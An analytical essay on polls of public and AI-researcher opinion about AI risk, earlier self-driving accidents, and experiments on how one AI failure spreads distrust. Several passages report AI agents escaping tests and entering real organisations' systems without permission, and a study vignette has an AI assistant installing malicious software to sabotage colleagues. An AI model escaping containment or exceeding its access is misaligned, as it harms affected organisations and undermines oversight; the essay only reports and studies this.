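The table below draws on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. It also includes a Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

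| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults; published 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Politico | 2,064 US adults; 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
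| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos | Autumn | Risk of AI hacking secure systems, and of human extinction | 73% high for hacking, 33% high for extinction |
| CBS News | 2,051 US adults; 16–18 September | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, or that people will misuse it | Most worry about AI acting alone, and even more about misuse |
| AP-NORC | US adults; autumn | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

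Three polls from that autumn reported the same figure, 73%, for different concerns. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The headline of The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this harm a "disaster", though someone worried about mass unemployment could have given the same answer.

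### Why the shares differ so much

Much of the gap between the 73% who are concerned about human survival and the 33% who see a high risk of extinction comes from which answers each pollster counts. The stronger answers are much closer, with 38% very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll and 37% in Politico's calling the risk significant or almost certain. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. That poll ran in late May and early June, before the summer's incidents.

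About a third of Americans seem to take the possibility of extinction very seriously, and another quarter to a third will accept a milder statement about it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) includes the second group in its headline. But the majority in the Politico poll depends on the 26% who called the risk moderate, so "terrified" seems too strong.

People can also be "concerned" about a danger they think is unlikely, because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of ending humanity could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and tell ABC that the risk wasn't high.

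People's answers also depend on which danger they are asked about. In the ABC poll, the same people judged both dangers, and the share who saw a high risk was 40 points larger for hacking than for extinction. AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer, so hacking was easy to imagine. Hacking is also closer to a Chernobyl moment than extinction is, since the executives in the Axios report thought a cyberattack was the most likely disaster. But hacking a secure system could mean stealing some passwords or cutting off a country's electricity, so the 73% who saw a high risk of hacking did not necessarily expect a national blackout.

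Surveys that ask people for a number can get very different answers. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) cites two surveys from that year in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% in one and 15% in the other. The survey with the lower answer offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, and this may have nudged people towards small numbers. AI Impacts argues that people's real estimate must be well below 15%, since they consider several other threats more serious. But people who give 45% to one global risk and 69% to another could easily give 15% to AI and more to nuclear war. Perhaps the gap is better explained by the paper's aside that true attitudes may not exist, since many people had probably never thought of a number until somebody asked them for one.

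### A fear that few people vote on

The poll that Jain describes also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI could end humanity but did not name it, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name it. About two-thirds of those who named AI must have had some other reason, such as jobs or data centres.

The phrase "don't care" in the title of Jain's piece is too harsh. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone may reasonably pick the cost of living because it affects them every week. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. A pollster who asked only for his biggest worry would have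 recorded only job loss.

TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that job losses are also the biggest fear in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, in which most Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. A politician could therefore run against AI without an accident, because many voters already fear job losses.

### People who misuse AI

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS found the same order. Many people would therefore be quick to look for a human culprit after a disaster, and some might never blame the technology.

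The public might well blame an AI company for a disaster. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. An executive who blamed the disaster on a criminal customer would be asking people who don't trust him to believe him. This distrust covers the industry's leaders as a group, so a company with a good safety record could suffer for a rival's mistake. The polls on the pace of development are more useful for judging whether the public would go further and reject AI itself.

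### Slower, but not stopped

According to CBS News, most Americans want AI development to slow down and very few want it to stop. The other polls seem to show more support for stopping. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue.

The answer choices explain much of the difference. Quinnipiac's "stop" option lasted only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47% chose to slow down instead. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits, so those who wanted slower progress had to pick whichever option seemed closer to their view. None of these answers implies wanting to get rid of AI, and someone who calls today's AI good enough presumably wants to keep it.

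Support for safety standards also suggests that people expect AI to stay, since those who hoped to abolish it would have little reason to set standards for it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to promote technological innovation, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control.

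*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. In it, 48.6% said AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 49.5% disagreed that creating it would be wrong. Because the two shares add up to less than 100%, they could in principle be entirely different people, so these two figures alone don't show that many people think AI is dangerous but acceptable.

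People's behaviour is better evidence that they can fear AI without rejecting it. Quinnipiac's earlier poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in March that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it soured. People also keep using other things they distrust, such as social media. If that pattern held after an accident, AI could become much less popular without losing many customers, and the third claim in the discrediting fear would be wrong, at least about sales. But politicians also respond to public opinion, so developers could still lose permission to build larger systems.

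Public support for AI also varies widely with the task, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of research on public opinion. Someone may dislike AI in weapons but welcome it in hospitals. This is a reason to doubt that one accident would discredit all AI, although that distinction would be harder to keep if the accident involved a general-purpose model that might work for both armies and hospitals.

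AI also seems to have less goodwill to lose than nuclear power did. Slightly over half of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants in the late 1970s, whereas only 35% now think AI is developing at about the right speed or too slowly. These are different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. If AI does have less goodwill, support could fall less after an accident, and few people might defend AI when politicians proposed to restrict it.

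### Britain and Australia

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's effects on the economy, half expect those effects to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expects civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, which covers the same study, adds that only 28% of the public consider AI positive for the UK and 24% for humanity, compared with 47% and 43% of university students.

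The study, which is not about accidents, suggests another way the public could turn against AI. If the people who expect mass unemployment and unrest are right, AI could lose public support over several years without an explosion, blackout or crash. People in the industry who prepare only for a sudden disaster might miss this.

An Australian poll by Ready Research seems to show the opposite priorities. According to PauseAI's list of polls, 64% of Australians want their government to focus on catastrophic outcomes from AI, compared with 25% for job losses and 5% for bias. But people's main worries aren't necessarily the problems they want a government to work on. A voter could worry daily about her job and still think preventing an engineered pandemic is more the government's responsibility. The figures also come from campaigners, who had reason to include a poll that supported their case.

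### Who would regret a backlash

The first claim in the discrediting fear, that a large AI accident will happen, has some public support, though the Forecasting Research Institute's 35% figure suggests less than the headlines imply. The fourth claim, that a stall in AI would be a loss, probably has less support than the first. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the reverse. Only 13% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a bad thing.

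The share who would regret a stall is probably higher than 13%, since people can want AI to slow down and still be sorry to see it abandoned. It may not be much higher than the 34% who expect AI to do them more good than harm. Some people would also lose money from a stall whatever they thought of AI, such as data-centre construction workers and anyone whose pension is invested in AI companies.

Just over half of the AI researchers in the University College London survey saw more benefits than risks in AI. If an accident discredited AI, researchers could lose their funding and a technology they believe in, and executives could lose their companies, so both have reason to fear the public's reaction as well as the accident. A member of the public who already thinks AI is moving too fast and does more harm than good would mainly fear the accident, and might be relieved by strict new rules afterwards.

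## Whether opinion turned after earlier AI accidents

Several AI accidents have made the news, and pollsters had asked about the technology shortly before some of them. None came close to Chernobyl in scale, so they are only a rough test of whether people blame AI as a whole when one system fails.

### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. CBS News reported that this was the first time a self-driving car had killed someone outside the car. Uber took its self-driving cars off the road.

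AAA, an American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash (Korosec 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). The table adds later results from AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

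| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Well-known accidents since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | No single one |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

A 10-point rise is too large to be due to chance in surveys of around a thousand people. Most of the rise remained a year later, but by 2022 fear had fallen well below its level before the crash. If the crash caused the rise, the effect lasted between one and about four years.

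The Uber crash probably doesn't account for the whole rise from 63%. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that the driver of a Tesla also died in a crash in California that March. Fear after the two deaths was still lower than in early 2017, before either had happened, so the 63% may have been an unusually low reading. The largest rise in the table, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, didn't follow any one famous accident.

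Comparisons over many years are also shaky, because AAA may have changed the answers that drivers could choose. In April 2018, just after the Uber crash, 73% were afraid and 20% trusted the cars, leaving only 7% who gave neither answer. In 2025, according to KQAK's *AAA*, 61% were afraid, 13% trusted the cars and 26% were unsure. Fear and trust were therefore both lower in 2025 than in April 2018.

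People can be afraid to ride in a driverless car without wanting to get rid of the technology. MIT Technology Review reported that the share of millennials who were afraid rose from 49% to 64% after the crash, yet more than half of all drivers still wanted some self-driving features in their next car. A year later, according to Insurance Journal (2019), 55% of Americans expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029. AAA asked only about cars, so its results show at most that distrust spread from one company's self-driving cars to every company's.

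### Cruise and its competitors

The self-driving car business continued after the Uber crash, although Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began charging passengers for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018. Its service area included Tempe, where Herzberg had died nine months earlier.

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless services across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding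 the robotaxi business.

Waymo kept its permits. Within five months California had allowed it to expand into Los Angeles, and by the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. AAA's surveys show no jump in fear either, with 68% afraid in 2023 and 66% in 2024. (AAA usually interviews drivers in January, so the 2024 survey almost certainly came after the accident.)

Regulators and passengers therefore treated Cruise much as they would treat an airline with a bad safety record. This is fairly strong evidence that one accident need not bring down a whole industry. But the accident injured only one person, a human driver had started it, and Cruise's conduct afterwards gave regulators a reason to punish that company in particular. Regulators and the public might respond differently to an accident that had a thousand victims and involved an honest company.

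Driverless taxis also grew without ever becoming popular. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that 71% of American adults would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable. That 23% is about 60 million people, far more than any robotaxi company can carry, so a company with a permit can grow without majority approval.

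### Experiments on failures of government AI

Polls taken before and after a crash can't separate its effect on opinion from the effects of everything else that happened in between. Experiments can do this better because the researchers decide who reads about which failure. Two teams have used experiments to study spillover, the spread of distrust from a failed AI system to others.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with a total of 3,724 people. In the first, 205 people read an article, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32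 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

The gap was modest, at 0.36 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. This ratio is called Cohen's *d*. It means that a randomly chosen person who had read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect was almost the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people with a technical background (0.34), so expertise did not obviously reduce it.

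Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as more alike than human beings. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 and that of people at 4.46, a large difference (*d* = 0.96). The team then found two ways to make the spillover disappear:

- When 403 people took part in a version about unemployment benefits, some read that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and had little in common with the others. Their ratings were 4.64 for another algorithm and 4.45 for another person, too close to distinguish.
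- In a study of 304 people, an algorithm working alone scored 5.39. An algorithm that assisted a human decision-maker scored 4.30, slightly below the 4.60 for a person.

AI companies could make both arguments after an accident, by stressing that their systems are different or that a person is in charge. The arguments might not work as well outside an experiment, because the participants had no reason to doubt the researchers, whereas most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

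In another study, 299 people read about the same kind of error in benefit payments, made by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. An accident may therefore do more damage to the rest of the industry if people remember it as a failure of AI rather than of one company.

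The studies also found that participants who read about an algorithm's failure said they were less willing to apply for public services from an agency that used an algorithm, with effects between 0.27 and 0.55. Participants only stated their intentions, and none had to give up a real payment.

The design's main weakness is that nobody read about an agency where nothing went wrong. People may already have expected more mistakes from algorithms, so the results can't show how much the failure itself changed their minds. In some of the studies, everyone was told that 35–40% of benefit calculations were wrong anyway, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The spillover was also narrow, since the second algorithm did much the same job as the first, and someone who distrusts Kentucky's benefits software might still keep using a chatbot.

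### Judging all AIs by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared bad conduct with ordinary conduct. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues' work suffered. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job.

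Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to act immorally, again from 1 to 7. The sabotage raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. In both cases, participants judged the whole group more harshly because of one member's behaviour, and the difference between the two increases was small enough to be due to chance.

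The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The average for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, or about 0.8 standard deviations, while the average for humans hardly changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. The difference between these two changes explained about 4% of the variation not explained by other factors (partial eta squared 0.04), which most psychologists would call a small to medium effect.

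This is good evidence that one AI's behaviour can affect what people think of all AIs, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence of a double standard. Everyone has met thousands of humans, so people learn almost nothing about humanity from a story about one bad office assistant. Most people know much less about AI systems, so they learn more from the same story. If that explains the spillover, it should shrink as people gain experience with AI.

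Even after the sabotage, participants rated AIs in general as less immoral than they rated humans in either version of the story. Their belief that AIs might do good barely fell, from 4.95 to 4.73, so a person could think AI somewhat more dangerous after the story and still see plenty of use for it.

Both teams surveyed people right after they read a short text. Manoli and colleagues suggest repeating the test weeks or months later. That would be worth doing because support for nuclear power partly recovered within months of Three Mile Island. Neither team asked whether anyone should stop or slow AI. Reading a paragraph about a fictional assistant is also very different from living through a week without electricity, so a real disaster could have a much larger or longer-lasting effect.

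### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had escaped from tests and entered real organisations' systems without permission. More cases emerged over the following weeks. These were the first widely reported incidents in which AI systems did something like what people had warned about, so they are the best available test of whether an AI accident changes public opinion of AI in general.

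Four questions allow a rough comparison:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Economist/YouGov) | 71%, May | 63%, late July |
| Don't trust AI to make ethical decisions (Economist/YouGov) | About 75%, around 1 June | 73%, late July |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September |
| AI could get out of control and threaten humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | Roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, autumn |

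On the first question, opinion probably did not become friendlier to AI after the incidents, although the published figures make it look that way. The May answers (YouGov, 2026) add up to 100%: 71% too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. The July answers (YouGov, 2026), with 63% too fast, add up to only 89%, so about 11% must have been unsure or given no answer. Without them, the July figures become 71% (63 ÷ 89) too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow, the same as in May.

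Most people already thought AI was moving too quickly before the summer. In January, 59% of voters said so in a Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC's 64% from the autumn, which Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) also reports, is only slightly higher. But comparing different pollsters' results is a poor way to measure a change of a few points.

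Answers to the question on ethics didn't change much either. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, reported that three-quarters of Americans thought AI incapable of ethical decisions, and in July 73% said they didn't trust it to make such decisions. The wording may have differed slightly, but even with identical wording, a two-point gap would be well within the margin of error.

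Quinnipiac's figures are the most useful because they span the whole summer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the Quinnipiac University Poll put the figure at 53%, so the large rise came before the incidents and did not continue after them.

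The incidents may still have had some effect. YouGov ran its July poll within days of the first disclosures, when many people may not have heard of them. Asking about "daily life" is also a poor way to measure fear of agents attacking computer networks, since someone can think such attacks very dangerous and still find AI useful for writing emails. But if the incidents had noticeably turned the public against AI, the answers to at least one of the four questions should have shifted.

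### Why two pollsters seem to disagree

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), however, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll taken on 18–21 September. That would be roughly four in ten Americans overall. Reuters/Ipsos, by contrast, found voters about as likely as a year earlier to say that AI could threaten humankind.

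Wording probably explains a lot of this. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI *could* get out of control, and people who already thought so in 2025 had no stronger answer to give in 2026. "Very serious", on the other hand, measures how strongly people feel. Imagine 100 people, of whom 62 think in both years that AI could threaten humanity. In the first year 25 of them call its risks very serious, and in the second year 42 do. One pollster would report no change and the other a sharp rise, and both would be right. (Only the 62 comes from a real poll.)

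The two polls also covered different people. Reuters/Ipsos's figure is for voters, while YouGov's is for all adult citizens, including many nonvoters, who tend to be younger. This difference could account for a few percentage points, but it is unlikely to make steady opinion look like a quick rise.

YouGov's September poll began less than a week after Dario Amodei called for slower development, and less than two weeks after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning. The July poll came before both. If most of the rise in concern happened between July and September, those warnings are at least as likely a cause as the incidents. A comparison with August 2025 would also understate any rise that had partly faded by the time Reuters/Ipsos asked again.

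### Warnings, jobs, bills and the election

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better than theirs. He thinks the public was more ready to listen, and that a claim can seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

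But the warnings are hard to separate from the incidents. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test. An accident that most people barely noticed could have alarmed insiders, whose warnings then reached the public. The incidents would then have affected opinion indirectly, through people the public had some reason to believe. A pollster who asked only about the incidents would miss this effect.

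Worry about jobs was also growing. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. This increase could have happened without an AI accident, and people who fear for their jobs may well give more negative answers to every other question about AI.

Electricity is a more recent complaint. RealClearPolling described a poll from early 2026 in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Those who named blackouts were presumably worried that too many data centres would overload the grid. If hackers ever did use AI to cut off the power, some of the public would already be expecting AI to cause blackouts.

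The November midterm elections may also have influenced opinion. In YouGov's September poll, Democrats were 24 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. President Trump had rejected new limits on AI, so some Democrats may have been expressing their opinion of him. There is no obvious reason for fear of an accident to follow party lines this closely, though people in both parties often adopt the views of politicians they trust when a danger is unfamiliar.

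All of these causes were at work during the same few months, and national polls can't measure how much each contributed. The latest poll discussed here is from early October, so it is too early to tell whether the September rise lasted. The long-term trend is clearer. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, has asked Americans several times whether AI's potential or its risks come closer to their view. Between 2020 and 2026, a period with no accident like Chernobyl, the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49%, while the share choosing the potential fell from about 52% to 43%.

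### Opposition to data centres

The clearest turn against any part of the AI industry also happened without a great accident. Lichtenberg reports that three separate pollsters and trackers, Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, all identified February and March 2026 as the months when Americans turned against data centres. Until then opinion had been split about evenly three ways. Afterwards most people were opposed. (*Fortune*, which published the article, says its journalists used generative AI for research and an editor checked the facts.)

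By September, Gallup and Economist/YouGov had both found at least 71% of Americans opposed to a data centre in their own area, close to the 73% who opposed a local nuclear plant two months after Chernobyl. Opposing a local data centre doesn't mean rejecting AI, because people can object to almost any large building near their homes, and a data centre brings noise and higher bills without many permanent jobs. Many people who opposed a local reactor didn't reject nuclear power either, but utilities still had to find somewhere to build.

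This hostility has already had consequences, even without a disaster that people blamed on AI. According to Lichtenberg, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

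Existing opposition will also make the effect of a real disaster harder to measure. If 71% of people already oppose a local data centre, an accident can raise that figure by at most 29 points. A small rise could mean either that people took the accident calmly or that most had made up their minds before it happened.

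## How fear of an accident relates to belief in existential risk

The fear that an accident will turn the public against AI assumes that people survive the accident and still have some say over what happens next. No single event could therefore both discredit AI in this way and cause human extinction, although a discrediting accident could happen years before extinction.

Expecting an AI accident that turns the public against AI can make a person think human extinction from AI is more likely or less likely. Suppose a researcher gives such an accident a 40% chance. She puts the risk of extinction at 4% if it happens, because governments would then act, and at 10% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 10%, or 7.6%. If she came to think the accident was 80% likely, that estimate would fall to 5.2%. But whatever changed her mind about accidents, such as doubts about whether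 anyone can control these systems, might also make her more pessimistic about extinction. We therefore can't work out by reasoning alone whether people who hold one fear are more likely to hold the other.

A low answer in a survey about extinction may also reflect a guess about backlash. Someone might say 2% because he thinks AI is harmless, or because he expects an early accident to frighten governments into acting in time. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to remove that guess by telling people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was around 50%, but the respondents were the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the median was around 70%.

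### Who holds which fear

Michael Wooldridge fears that AI could suffer the fate of the airship, but he thinks people overstate the existential threat.

Geoffrey Hinton's view is nearly the opposite. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. He also expects a Chernobyl-like accident, but he hopes it will make leaders pay attention and doesn't seem to consider the reaction a loss.

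Stuart Russell, like Hinton, fears extinction and would welcome a slowdown. A newspaper could quote both men alongside Wooldridge under a headline about an AI catastrophe, but the disaster Wooldridge warns of is a public revolt that stalls AI, which would be something of a relief to Russell and Hinton.

It is harder to name someone who clearly holds both fears, though Dario Amodei may. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and his company is among those planning for a public revolt after a disaster. But his estimate could include outcomes short of extinction, and he has called for slower development himself. Someone could hold both fears if they thought an angry public might shut down the cautious companies while secret military projects, or foreign ones, carried on. Amodei may reason this way, but that is a guess.

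There is also no sure example of someone who fears neither an accident that turns the public against AI nor an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, but he could still worry that a crash or a blackout would ruin the field's reputation. Greg Notch, the security executive who called a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched", was rejecting one scenario and may take others seriously.

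### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts, which catalogued American polls on AI, has also surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the third survey, from October 2023. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

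Respondents each received one of three questions, at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

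The mean is so much higher than the median because the answers cluster near zero, while a few are much higher. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 20, 40 and 80%, the median would be 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean would be 16.2%, and the two highest answers would account for about three-quarters of it. Changing the highest answer from 80% to 100% would raise the mean to 18.2% but leave the median at 5%.

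Researchers' answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 percentage points. That range can't start below zero, so it must end at 19% or higher, and at least a quarter of the researchers therefore gave 19% or more. Saying that researchers put the risk at 5%, or at 16%, is a poor summary of a group that disagreed this much.

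The third question has a strange result. Researchers asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The first kind of extinction is included in the second, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a loss of control probably made extinction easier to imagine.

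### The newest results

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations (about 10%), and that 1,580 remained after the team removed people invited by mistake. On the general question about future AI advances, the median answer had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report from SMARTmania, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

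The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates how much answers changed. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and a small shift can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only about two points. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, so the new figure of 51% is at the top of the old range.

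These answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them and came well before the incidents of summer 2026. According to Portfolio, the survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts drew its list from. The survey can't show whether the executives and insiders who expect a major incident within a year also expect extinction.

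### Researchers who could hold both fears

The surveys give some idea of how many researchers see a serious chance of extinction but would still be sorry to lose AI, though they included no question about an accident that discredits AI. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought that machines able to do every task better than people were more likely to have good effects than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48.4% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. So about a third of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484) were optimistic overall but fairly worried about disaster.

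The 2024 answers on the pace of development support the same conclusion. Asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% of researchers chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The 63% who didn't want a slowdown and the 51% who gave extinction at least a 10% chance add up to 114%, so at least 14% must belong to both groups. Someone can believe in existential risk without wanting AI to slow down, let alone hoping for a disaster that would force it to.

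Those researchers might also see a backlash as misguided. In 2023, 55% of the 671 respondents to a question said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This is some support for the idea that researchers fear an unreasonable public, but it is indirect, because nobody mentioned an accident to them, and an accident would give the public a better reason for concern.

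### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and he objected to some that required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything.

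That objection applies to the question on which most respondents were optimists. The three questions in the table above don't include the assumption. On the question that does, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, slightly fewer than on any of the other three.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. This is a better objection, because if respondents have to supply their own story, one may picture an engineered virus and another a slow surrender of power to machines. Their percentages would then be estimates of different events. The odd result for the question about control suggests that small changes in the story affect people's answers.

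Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. The effect on AI researchers may be smaller because they are more used to numbers, but 5% is still not a measurement in the way an engine failure rate is.

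Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 that the estimates are useful even if unreliable. She says people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Governments also have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and she would rather they heard from thousands of informed people than relied on unwritten guesses. The first point is convincing, because a researcher who answers 10% may not mean exactly 10% but is not calling the idea absurd.

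### Objections to the sample

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation to take part, and suspected that those who replied were junior people with less email to answer, or people keen to have their voices heard. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI very seriously.

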